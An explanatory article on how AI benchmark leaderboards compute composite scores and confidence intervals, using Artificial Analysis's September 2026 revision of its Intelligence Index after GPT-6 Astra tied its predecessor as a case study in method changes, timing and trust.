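# Why AI benchmark leaderboards change their methods after an unexpected ranking, and what that does to trust in the scores

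## How a leaderboard turns model runs into a ranking

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by their scores on one or more benchmarks, or by human votes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers quote leaderboards when they release a model, and buyers consult them when they choose one. Sometimes an operator publishes a rank that surprises people and then changes how it calculates the score. For example, in early September the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index one day after scoring OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra level with its predecessor.

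Whether such a change is reasonable depends on what goes into the score. The operator chooses tasks, runs each model on them, grades the answers, combines the grades and publishes a ranking. Another operator could have made different choices at every step.

### Choosing the tasks and running the model

The Intelligence Index is a composite index, a weighted average of several benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis' methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists nine benchmarks for version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026.

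| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Runs per task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce business documents from a project's files | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated office apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of real open-source projects | 132 | 3 | 15% |
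| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do software tasks at a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Do scientific research tasks at a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, or decline to guess | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert academic questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

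The choice of tasks determines which models a benchmark can distinguish. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but seven leading models solved 30 of them on all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis counts only the other 40. If a new model gains ten points on those 40 problems, its gain across all 70 would be less than six points. People in the field call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score near the maximum.

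The operator also decides whether to publish the questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not, and raise its score without a matching gain in ability. To guard against this, some benchmarks use a held-out test set, whose questions or answers stay private. When it launched version 5 of its index in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) put 60% of the weight on such benchmarks. But outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes.

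The model then runs in a harness, the software that gives it prompts and tools, sets its time and token limits (a token is a word or piece of a word), and collects its answers. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 harness allows up to 500 steps. FrontierCode allows up to 500 turns and also sets a time limit. When time runs out, the grader scores the code as it stands, so a slow model can lose points it would have earned with another hour.

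These details can make two operators' results for the same model incomparable. Surge AI, the company behind GDP.pdf, sends each model the raw PDF file. Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself and adds page images where the model accepts them. The two also use different graders, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the scores directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, found an average score of 0.55 over 16 runs of one model. Other published figures differed, which Epoch AI attributed to evaluation settings. It could not identify which settings, because operators often do not report their prompt or their temperature (how random the model's word choices are).

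The operator also picks an effort setting, which controls how much computation the model may use for reasoning before it answers. The "max" or "high" after a model's name on a leaderboard refers to this setting. The operator must also decide how to handle failed runs. On GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis scores errors and missing attempts as zero, so an outage can lower a model's score as much as a wrong answer.

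### Grading the answers and combining the scores

The grader marks answers as right or wrong, or as better or worse. It can be a program, an answer key, a language model or a person. On Terminal-Bench, a program runs a set of tests, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. On HLE-Diamond, a language model compares each answer with the answer key.

After choosing a grader, the operator still has to decide how to count partial success. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria spread over 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and an attempt earns credit in the headline score only if it meets every criterion for its task. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. On a task with 13 criteria, it would get full marks on 0.95¹³, or 51%, of attempts. A model with a 98% chance per criterion would get full marks on 77%. The two models would be 26 points apart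 in the headline score, but only 3 points apart in an average over criteria, which Artificial Analysis reports as a secondary figure.

The composite formula is a weighted sum:

S = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + ... + wn·sn, where w1 + w2 + ... + wn = 1

Here each s is a model's score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. With the weights in the table, CritPt's 40 physics problems share 10 index points, so each is worth a quarter of a point and four can move a model by a whole point. One AA-Omniscience question contributes about 0.003 points through accuracy, which accounts for 10 of that benchmark's 15 points.

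Changing the weights can also create or remove a tie, even when the models' scores stay the same. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a weight of 20% to GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark of professional work, and 6% to CritPt. By September it had set both at 10%. If two models had identical scores except that model A led by ten points on GDPval-AA and model B led by ten on CritPt, A would be 1.4 index points ahead under the June weights and tied with B under the September weights.

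Elo ratings, a method from chess, are calculated from pairwise comparisons. A grader or voter picks the better of two answers, and a program finds the ratings that best fit all the verdicts. A larger gap between two models' ratings means the higher-rated model is expected to win a larger share of comparisons. Because only the gaps are meaningful, the operator has to set one model's rating to a fixed value, and a model's rating can change when new models join even though its own answers stay the same.

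The Intelligence Index contains both kinds of score. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis sets the Elo rating of GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000. It then subtracts 500 from each model's rating, divides by 2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points comes to 0.75 points on the index. The firm freezes a model's rating when it adds the model, so later comparisons do not change the model's index score.

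The published result is a short list of whole numbers. In October, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, GPT-6 Astra at 57, GPT-6.1 Sol at 55 and Gemini 4 Argon at 50. Rounding alone can turn scores of 57.4 and 57.6 into a one-point gap. A rank doesn't show the size of the gaps at all, though a one-point lead is much weaker evidence than a five-point lead.

### Why a small gap may be noise

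A score is an estimate, and repeating the whole evaluation with a new set of questions would give a somewhat different one. Part of the difference is sampling error, because the operator asks only some of the possible questions and another selection would have suited some models better. The rest is run-to-run variation, because models generate text partly at random and the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

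If a model passes a share p of a benchmark's n pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error from sampling is √(p(1−p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. A model that passes half of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so its interval is roughly ±12 points. With 3,000 questions, the standard error is under 1 point.

In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares language models with people on 37 questions, the best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. After accounting for the limited sample of questions, the limited sample of people, and variation between runs, the lower bound at 95% confidence was the 86th percentile. Of these three sources of uncertainty, variation between runs contributed the least.

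Running each task several times reduces run-to-run variation but adds no new questions. Three runs of 66 tasks make 198 attempts, but using 198 as the sample size makes the confidence interval too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that evaluations are experiments and need the same statistics that other sciences use. One remedy is a "clustered" standard error, which groups repeated attempts at the same question. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, cites Miller for the finding that clustered errors can be more than three times the usual ones. It also points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

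More runs do help where run-to-run variation is large. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), a separate index of how faithfully different companies serve the same model, went from 10 to 25 runs per question on its long-document test, and the average 95% interval on that test narrowed from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. The interval on the composite narrowed from ±5.5 to ±4.3. The firm also corrected two answer keys and updated the grader, so the extra runs may not account for all of the narrowing.

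Artificial Analysis's methodology page for version 5.0.1 gives no confidence interval for the Intelligence Index itself, but the published task counts allow a rough calculation. The calculation leaves out AA-Briefcase and the part of AA-Omniscience that measures false answers. If each remaining task is pass or fail, a model passes half of them, and repeated runs of a task always agree, the standard error of the weighted sum is about 1.5 index points, which gives an interval of about ±3. This is on the pessimistic side for the benchmarks included, since repeated runs do not always agree and a 50% pass rate gives the widest interval. The interval applies to one model's score as an estimate of its ability on tasks like these. For someone who cares only about these exact tasks, run-to-run variation is the only relevant error.

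Comparing two models is easier than that figure suggests, because both faced the same questions. Miller recommends taking the difference question by question, which cancels out whatever makes a question hard for both models. Suppose two models each pass about half of 66 tasks. They get the same result on 60, and of the other six, A alone passes four and B alone passes two. A leads by 3 points. The standard error of that lead is 3.7 points with the paired method, against about 8.7 if the two scores are treated as unrelated. Even with pairing, A's lead is smaller than its standard error.

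By this estimate, the October gap between 58 and 57 is too small to show which model is better. The gap between 58 and 50 probably reflects a real difference on this kind of task. The gap between 58 and 55 may or may not, and finding out would require question-level results for both models.

### Three kinds of revision

A revision is any change to the tests, weights, harness, grading or rules that alters published scores. How to interpret the older scores after a revision depends on what the operator changed.

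Some revisions correct an error, so the operator measures the same thing more accurately. In August Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that graded three of its benchmarks and adopted a repaired grader and updated tasks for a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, the largest increase was 2.7 points, and the firm reissued all its published scores. After a correction, the old scores are worse estimates of the same quantity, and nobody has a reason to keep using them, provided the operator rescores the older models too. Otherwise the list mixes corrected and uncorrected scores, and a new model may gain or lose places because of when it was added.

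Other revisions change what the index measures by changing the tests or their weights. In June Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, an instruction-following test it considered saturated, and gave more weight to tasks in which a model works through many steps with tools. The earlier scores are still valid for the old mix of tests, but subtracting an old score from a new one gives a meaningless result. Claude Opus 5 led the index in August with 63, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led it in October with 58, after several changes of tests and weights. A reader who compared those two scores directly would conclude that the best models had got worse.

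The operator can also change which models may appear, how many versions a developer may submit, and whether a developer may test versions privately and publish only the best. An earlier ranking can be unfair even if each score accurately records its own run. If one developer tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the highest score, noise alone will tend to put that score above the true level of all ten. Rescoring the old answers does not remove this advantage. To correct for it, the operator would have to know how many attempts were made for each entry.

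Leaderboard operators often combine different kinds of changes in one release, as Artificial Analysis did in September when it added new tests and corrected answer keys. A reader who sees only the scores before and after the release cannot tell how much each change affected a model's score.

### What can lie behind an unexpected ranking

A model's ranking is unexpected if it conflicts with its predecessor's ranking, its results on other tests or users' experience. Each of these comparisons can be misleading. The predecessor may owe its score to a lucky run, other benchmarks may share the same public questions, and users may be responding to speed or tone, which most of these tests do not measure.

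The simplest explanation is that the model is no better, at least at what the index covers, in which case the ranking is informative and nothing needs repair. The model may instead be better in ways the test barely detects, because the test is saturated or gives little weight to the abilities that improved. The run may also have been faulty, for example because a time limit cut off correct work, the operator counted a provider's error as a zero, or the grader rejected good answers. Finally, the difference could be noise that another set of runs would reverse.

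Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they call for different checks. Repeated runs show how much a score moves by chance. Logs of errors and timeouts, and a hand check of rejected answers, can expose a faulty run. To check for insensitivity, the operator can look at whether the strongest models already solve most of the tasks, and whether harder tasks of the same type separate them. New tests are a remedy for insensitivity, but if the run was faulty, they may hide the fault without fixing it. If the model is no better at the work the index was meant to cover, new tests that raise its rank do so by measuring something else.

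## The September 2026 revision of the Artificial Analysis index

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026, it presented the model as a large step beyond its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for Sol.

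On 3 September Artificial Analysis published its own result for Astra, a score of 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, the same as Sol's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 66, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was also ahead of Astra. The next day the firm released version 4.2, which ranked Astra second, 4 points above Sol. By 9 September it had also released version 4.3, in which Astra and Fable 5.1 shared first place at 53 and Sol had 47.

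All of these scores fell because the new tests were harder, but the gaps between the other leading models changed little. Fable 5.1 was 5 points ahead of Sol under version 4.1.1 and 6 points ahead under version 4.3. Claude Opus 5, which had scored 63 in August, went from 2 points ahead of Sol to 4. Astra, the new model, gained the most relative to Sol, going from a tie to a 6-point lead.

### The launch-day result

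Reports differ on Astra's initial rank among 202 models. The Korean journalist 서 (2026) put it joint fifth in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* ("OpenAI's latest AI, Astra, in fifth place?"), while Artificial Analysis's own page, *GPT-6 Astra (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, listed it eighth.

Both reports can be right. If four models scored above 61 and four more, including Astra and Sol, rounded to 61, Astra would be joint fifth by rounded scores and could be eighth by unrounded ones. This is an inference, but it fits both reports. The 202 models are those that Artificial Analysis compares with Astra because they are in the same price class, not the full list, as the Korean article implied. The index chart on the same page drew on 643 models.

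The tie in the total hid large differences between Astra and Sol. Astra had fallen below its predecessor on four of the nine tests in the index:

- GDPval-AA, in which a model produces professional documents
- τ³-Banking, in which it handles banking requests with software tools
- SciCode, which tests scientific programming
- AA-LCR, which asks questions that require reasoning across long texts

Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, had fallen from 92% to 51%. This rate is roughly how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. Astra had also improved on AA-Briefcase, which the firm already ran but did not yet count in the index.

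The firm has since replaced its launch-day article with a new one at the same web address, so old links no longer lead to the original claim. The new article, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), is dated 9 September. It gives the score as 53 and does not mention the earlier 61.

서 quoted a Reddit user who wrote on launch day that Astra's tie with Sol made them question how far to trust the benchmark. The same article quoted The Decoder, a technology news site, as writing that existing benchmarks had failed to capture Astra's real progress, but it did not date that remark, which may have been published after the revision. Some of the praise that made the score look odd came from people with an interest in the matter. Greg Brockman, who called Astra a generational leap, is OpenAI's president. Jensen Huang, who declared that artificial general intelligence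 had arrived, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use.

Other observers accepted the score. On 4 September, the French trade publication LeMagIT published *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), with a headline about independent evaluators tempering OpenAI's claims. The article reported that a second evaluator, Vals AI, had not found a major advance either, though it credited Astra with strong agentic programming and far fewer hallucinations. By contrast, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that Epoch AI's index ranked Astra first at 166, with Sol at 162. The outside evidence was mixed, and the tie was not obviously a mistake.

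### What Artificial Analysis changed

The table gives the weights in the three versions, taken from the version history on Artificial Analysis's methods page. Some weights for version 4.1.1 come from subtraction. For example, the tests of agents had 34% in total and GDPval-AA had 20%, which leaves 14% for τ³-Banking. For two pairs of tests, the published totals give only the combined weight.

| Test | v4.1.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 | Other changes |
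|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 10% | 10% | New sampling and Elo anchor in v4.2 |
| τ³-Banking | 14% | 5% | – | Replaced in v4.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 5% | Added in v4.3 |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% | 15% | Added in v4.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 24% with SciCode | 10% | 10% | Moved from 2.1 to 4.0 in v4.3 |
| SciCode | 24% with Terminal-Bench | 10% | 10% | Longer time limit in grading from v4.2 |
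| Humanity's Last Exam | 18% with GPQA Diamond | 10% | 10% | |
| GPQA Diamond | 18% with Humanity's Last Exam | – | – | Dropped in v4.2 |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% | 10% | |
| AA-Omniscience | 12% | 15% | 15% | |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 5% | 5% | Corrected answer key and new grading prompt in v4.2 |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10% | 10% | Added in v4.2; image handling changed in v4.3 |

AA-Briefcase gives a model tasks from simulated business projects that run over several weeks and come with thousands of source files. Language models grade the work by checking whether it meets a list of requirements and by comparing two models' outputs to decide which has the better analysis and which has the better presentation. GDP.pdf draws on 4,592 pages of documents. To make room for these two tests, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that the best models had saturated, and cut the weight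 of several other tests.

AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience and CritPt have private questions or answers, so version 4.2 also raised the weight on held-out tests to 40%. The firm described that as double the earlier figure.

In the same release, the firm also repaired existing tests. SciCode's grader had stopped model-written programs after 60 seconds, so correct but slow programs counted as failures. The firm raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results. On AA-LCR, it corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer key and gave the grading model a new prompt. On GDPval-AA, it changed how it samples comparisons and anchored the Elo scale at a new point so that ratings would shift less when new models were added.

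These repairs affected three of the four tests on which Astra had fallen the day before. The fourth, τ³-Banking, lost almost two thirds of its weight on 4 September. Without SciCode, the four tests' combined share of the index fell from 40% on 3 September to 20% the next day. SciCode is excluded because its earlier weight is known only in combination with Terminal-Bench. Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR in version 5, in late October, which left none of the four in the index.

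τ³-Banking had left earlier, with version 4.3. Artificial Analysis replaced it with AutomationBench-AA, its own run of a test by the workflow software company Zapier. A model earns credit for each objective it completes, but if it breaks any of the task's guardrails, which are conditions it must leave intact, it gets zero for the whole task. The tasks are held out, which raised the private share of the index to 45%. Version 4.3 also moved from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 4.0, with harder tasks and revised time and computing allowances. The announcement has no date, but the Astra article of 9 September already uses its scores, so the firm released version 4.3 within five days of version 4.2.

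Astra's costs suggest that the new tasks were longer as well as harder. At the max setting, an average index task cost $1.67 to run on launch day and $3.26 under version 4.3, although OpenAI charged the same price per token both times.

### Where Astra's lead over Sol came from

The published figures are enough to calculate part of Astra's move from a tie with Sol to a 6-point lead. Each test contributes its weight times the difference between the two models' scores. For example, Astra led Sol by about 85 Elo points on AA-Briefcase when version 4.2 came out, which adds 0.6 points to its lead on the index. Artificial Analysis converts GDPval-AA ratings the same way.

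The next table does this for each test where the firm reported both models' scores or the difference between them. The row for all other tests is the published lead minus the amounts for these tests.

| Test | Astra compared with Sol | v4.1.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Accuracy up 4 points, hallucination rate down 41 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | About 45 Elo lower | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
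| AA-Briefcase | About 85 Elo higher, later 90 | – | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| GDP.pdf | 5 points higher, later 4 | – | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19.2 points higher | – | – | +1.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | About 8.5 points higher | – | – | +0.4 |
| All other tests | By subtraction | −1.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Published lead | | 0 | 4 | 6 |

These numbers are rounded, so tied models may differ by almost a point, and a lead of 6 could be anything from 5 to 7. The AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA differences come from the article of 9 September. AA-Omniscience did not change between the three versions, so its figures should hold for all of them. GDPval-AA changed on 4 September, so Astra's deficit there may have been larger or smaller the day before.

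Even so, the first column explains the tie fairly well. Astra gained about 2 index points over Sol on AA-Omniscience, nearly all of them by making up fewer answers, and lost the same amount on the rest of the index.

Astra gained 4 points on Sol with version 4.2, and about 1.1 of them come from the two new tests. The higher weight on AA-Omniscience adds 0.5, and the lower weight on GDPval-AA adds roughly 0.2, if Astra's deficit there was the same before the sampling change. The other 2.1 points or so, slightly more than half, come from the combined effect of new weights on the remaining tests, the removal of GPQA Diamond, and the repairs to SciCode and AA-LCR. Separating these effects would require both models' scores on each of these tests before and after the repairs.

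For the two repairs to account for all 2.1 points, Astra would have had to gain about 14 points relative to Sol on both SciCode and AA-LCR. That would be a large effect for a longer time limit and a corrected answer key, though not impossible, since the August change of graders had raised one model's index score by 2.7 points. The change in weights could more easily explain much of the difference. If Astra was 10 points behind Sol on τ³-Banking, cutting that test's weight from 14% to 5% would have raised Astra's index score by 0.9 points relative to Sol's without any change in either model's answers.

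Astra's 6-point lead over Sol in version 4.3 is easier to explain. About 3.4 points of it come from the tests that the firm added or upgraded in September, including 1.9 from Terminal-Bench 4.0.

The Terminal-Bench gap between Astra and Sol looks reliable. The test has only 66 tasks, but the 19-point difference is still more than twice its standard error, even if one treats the two scores as independent. The gap also appeared in a second harness. The index uses mini-swe-agent, while Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index runs OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Astra scored 56% there and Sol 37%, again a gap of 19 points, so a quirk of one harness is unlikely to explain the difference.

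The GDP.pdf gap is much weaker evidence. On 4 September Astra had 33.2% and Sol 28.2%. By 9 September, after the change to image handling, the figures were 31% and 27%. On 100 tasks, a gap of 4 or 5 points is smaller than its standard error if the two models' scores are treated as independent. The totals therefore don't show that the gap is real, though a task-by-task comparison might.

Astra's fall on GDPval-AA persisted after the firm changed the sampling, and it was still about 45 Elo points behind Sol. On the usual Elo scale, this means the judges would prefer Sol's work in about 56% of direct comparisons. The firm noticed that Astra took far fewer steps on these tasks, averaging 24 against 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. Astra may simply have stopped work on them sooner.

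On AA-Briefcase, Astra beat Sol on the checklist of requirements and the quality of its analysis, but Sol still led every model on presentation. GDPval-AA relies entirely on pairwise comparisons, in which a more polished document could well win. Giving AA-Briefcase a 15% weight and halving GDPval-AA's therefore shifted the index towards checkable requirements, which helped Astra. Someone who needs correct figures in a spreadsheet would probably consider that an improvement, but someone who has to send the document straight to a client might not.

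### The firm's explanation

When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2, it said it had been planning and building parts of version 5 for months and was releasing some of them early. It had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable through recent major launches, but the frontier had moved so quickly in the preceding weeks that an immediate interim update seemed important. The firm also wanted more realistic tasks and more private tests, to make gaming harder. In the announcement of version 4.3, it added that each change in the two releases "stands on its own merits".

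The claim about planning is easy to believe, because the tests weren't created in response to Astra's score. The launch-day page for Astra already listed AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA as separate tests, and the firm had AA-Briefcase ratings for 94 models. Zapier's paper on AutomationBench dates from April, and Surge AI's paper on GDP.pdf dates from July.

The concern about gaming justifies only some of the changes, such as the use of AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, whose tasks are private. GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are public, so a developer could train on them as easily as on the tests they joined or replaced. For those two, the firm has to rely on its other reasons, which are that the tasks are harder and closer to real work. Those are decent reasons, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 does separate Astra from Sol, by 19 points.

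The argument from stability is harder to reconcile with the date. It explains why the firm waited through the summer's launches, but not why it stopped waiting one day after the launch of Astra, which was as major as any of them. If the firm had released version 4.2 a week before Astra, every new model would have faced the same tests on its first day. If it had waited a few more weeks, the change would have looked less like a response to one result. The rapid pace of AI development is a reason to update soon, but it would have applied almost equally on 28 August or 20 September.

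After version 4 of the index appeared in January, the firm changed tests and weights in June and replaced graders in August. It then released four numbered versions in September alone, counting two small updates to judges and Elo ratings later in the month. The firm had also released versions in quick succession a year earlier, with version 2.1 on 5 August 2025, version 2.2 the next day and version 3.0 on 2 September. A revision one day after another event is therefore less unusual for this index than it would be for one that changes once a year.

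### Timing and motive

Artificial Analysis published a score that many people found surprising, and one day later it published a new version of the index that no longer produced that result. It said it had brought the changes forward. It also had to adjust how GDP.pdf handles images within days of adding the test, which suggests the revision was rushed.

The firm could also have foreseen which way Astra would move. It knew on 3 September that Astra had gained on AA-Briefcase. The headline charts on OpenAI's launch page showed Astra doing well on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench, the two tests that were added to the index in version 4.3. A third test from those charts, Terminal-Bench-Science, was added in version 5. This overlap does not prove that the firm chose tests to favour Astra, because developers like to show the newest hard tests on which their model leads, and an operator that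 wants to replace saturated tests will look at the same short list. Terminal-Bench 4.0 was also the successor to a test already in the index.

The public record does not establish why the firm released version 4.2 when it did. The tie with Sol may have prompted the release, because the firm thought its index had failed to register a real advance. The firm may also have wanted to end an embarrassing mismatch between its index and both other tests and users' impressions. Or version 4.2 may have been due that week anyway, and Astra happened to arrive first. All three explanations fit the record, and more than one could be true.

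Some details count against the idea that the firm chose tests simply to favor Astra. It gave the largest new weight to AA-Briefcase, where Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 were ahead of Astra, and Fable 5.1 still led the index under version 4.2. If the firm had wanted to please OpenAI, it would have done better to give more weight to GDP.pdf, where OpenAI's models held the top two places. But an operator can pick sensible tests and still be moved to act by one model's score, so these details are better evidence of why the firm chose those tests than of why it revised the index when it did.

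George Cameron, the firm's co-founder and chief product officer, came closest to a direct denial when he said in an interview in Seoul on 14 September that the revision was not a reaction to any specific event. The interviewer's article, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"* ("AA founder George Cameron in Korea: index overhaul unrelated to Motif's elimination") (장, 2026), presented his statement as an answer about Motif Technologies, a Korean company that was eliminated from a government AI programme despite scoring highest on the index among the entrants.

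Cameron was asked about a different controversy and probably had that one in mind, so it would be a stretch to treat the reply as a considered statement about Astra. Read literally, though, the statement that the change was not a response to any specific event covers Astra's score too. The article describes Astra's jump from 61 points to second place, then gives Cameron's general explanation that the index has to change as models' abilities change, and that scores and ranks naturally differ between versions. It contains no reply about why the release came on 4 September.

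Cameron also said that the firm applies a standardised method to every model and does not adapt it to particular ones. The September releases are consistent with the claim that all models face the same tests, since the regraded SciCode results and the new weights applied to Fable 5.1 as much as to Astra. But a firm can use the same tests for every model and still choose those tests after seeing how one model did.

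Artificial Analysis could narrow the question by publishing the dates on which it found the faults in SciCode and AA-LCR, and the scores Astra and Sol would have had under version 4.1.1 with only those faults fixed. If the corrected scores put Astra well ahead, the launch-day tie was partly a measurement error; if the two models were still level, Astra's lead in the revised index came from the choice of tests and weights. A fault logged in July and fixed in September would support the firm's account of long preparation. A fault found while the firm was examining Astra's disappointing result would raise the question of whether it had examined other models' results as closely.

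## Changing the tests and their weights

Much of Astra's gain in September came from new tests and new weights. Such changes can raise a model's score even if its answers stay the same. In an invented example, a new model and an older one have taken four equally weighted tests, A to D. Test C is saturated, so the operator replaces it with a harder test, E.

| Test | New model | Older model | Difference |
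|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 64 | −4 |
| C (dropped) | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 36 | +4 |
| E (replaces C) | 33 | 28 | +5 |

On tests A to D, both models average 65. With E in place of C, the new model averages 50.75 and the older one 49.5. Suppose the operator also decides that D is closer to real work than B, and sets the weights at 25% for A, 10% for B, 25% for E and 40% for D. The averages become 47.75 and 45.3. Rounded, a tie at 65 has become a lead of 48 to 45 for the new model, although both models' answers on A, B and D are the same as before. Neither model has got worse, but both averages have dropped by more than 17 points.

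The models scored the same on C, so it would have added nothing to the new model's lead at any weight. If the operator had favoured B instead, with 40% for B and 10% for D, the averages would have been 53.75 and 53.7, which is a tie again. All of these averages are correct, and which one is most useful depends on what the reader wants a model for.

### Saturation and version 4.0

Saturation is the most common reason for replacing a test. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. On AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored nearly 97%, with 0.2 points between them. These figures come from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder Andrew Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis.

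In January 2026 the firm dropped both tests from its index, along with LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. Version 4.0 added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt, according to the version history on Artificial Analysis's methods page. Seven tests stayed, and the firm gave equal weight to four categories (agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general). Audible's listing for *Artificial Analysis*, a podcast interview with the firm's founders, mentions saturation as a reason for dropping tests and describes one older style of coding test as trivial even for small models.

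The best score fell from 73 to about 50, which left more room for improvement but did not separate the leaders. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, GPT-5.2 scored 50, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 48.

A test can also be too hard to separate models. GPT-5.2 led CritPt with only about 11.5%. At the 6% weight CritPt carried from June, that score would put a model just 0.7 index points ahead of one that scored zero.

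CritPt soon became easier. By October the CritPt team had revised the problems, and Artificial Analysis was letting models run code and had narrowed the test to the 40-problem subset described earlier. The subset makes the leaders easier to tell apart, but it can overstate how well other models compare with the seven used to pick the problems. Suppose one of those seven solves all 30 dropped problems and half of the remaining 40, while a model outside the seven solves 20 of the dropped ones and half of the remaining 40. They tie at 50% on the subset, although the first solves 71% of the full set and the second 57%.

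An operator that replaces saturated tests also makes its index less useful for comparing weaker models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which the firm added in October, most of the open-weights models it ran scored under 10%. (Developers of open-weights models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run them.) Someone choosing between two small models would learn more from an easier test.

### Private questions

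Operators also replace tests because developers can train on public questions. When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience in October, it removed the 600 questions it had published, dropped saturated ones, and cut the total from 6,000 to 3,000. Artificial Analysis found that models scored an average of 2 points lower on the test's scale of −100 to 100, with a median fall of 0.6. Removing saturated questions should lower scores anyway, so the drop is weak evidence that most models had learned the published answers. But the average fall is well above the median, which suggests that a few models fell much further than the rest.

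Outsiders can't inspect private questions, so the operator or the test's owner has to find any wrong answers. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, and its makers cleaned and refined them with help from research communities. The result, HLE-Diamond, is now in the index. Artificial Analysis publishes sample tasks for AA-Briefcase and a new public sample for AA-Omniscience, so readers can at least judge what kind of question each test contains.

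Private tests also require more trust in whoever holds them. Artificial Analysis writes and runs AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience and ranks models on the results, and the two tests make up 30% of its current index. Another 15% comes from FrontierCode, whose owner, Cognition, sells an AI coding agent. Private questions can still leak, because an operator that tests a model over the internet has to send them to the company that runs the model.

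### The shift towards agent work

The third usual reason is that people increasingly use models as agents that work through many steps with tools, and operators want tests that resemble this use. Artificial Analysis described its June update as a shift in this direction. Just before October's revision, four such tests carried 40% of the index's weight, while in version 5, five carry 60%. This change is sensible if the index is meant to help people choose a model for real work.

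Such tasks take a long time to write and run, so the tests are small. AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science together have 359 tasks and make up 55% of the index. In January, VentureBeat reported that the firm estimated the index's 95% confidence interval at less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeats with certain models. But that estimate leaves out the error from having so few tasks.

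Scores on long tasks also depend more on how much computation the operator pays for. In version 5, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at low effort and 58 at max, which costs about ten times as much per task. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap between low and max doubled from 10 points in version 4.3 to 20 in version 5. Outsiders need a large budget to check a top score, and they may also need a lot of time. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the model took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase.

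There is also no settled way to measure agent work. GDPval-AA had the largest weight in the index in June and none in October, so the index measured professional work quite differently by then, although it was presented as tracking such work throughout.

### What changed in version 5

Artificial Analysis released version 5 on 27 October. The firm also launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one scale. The table compares the new weights with those in version 4.3.2, which were the same as in version 4.3.

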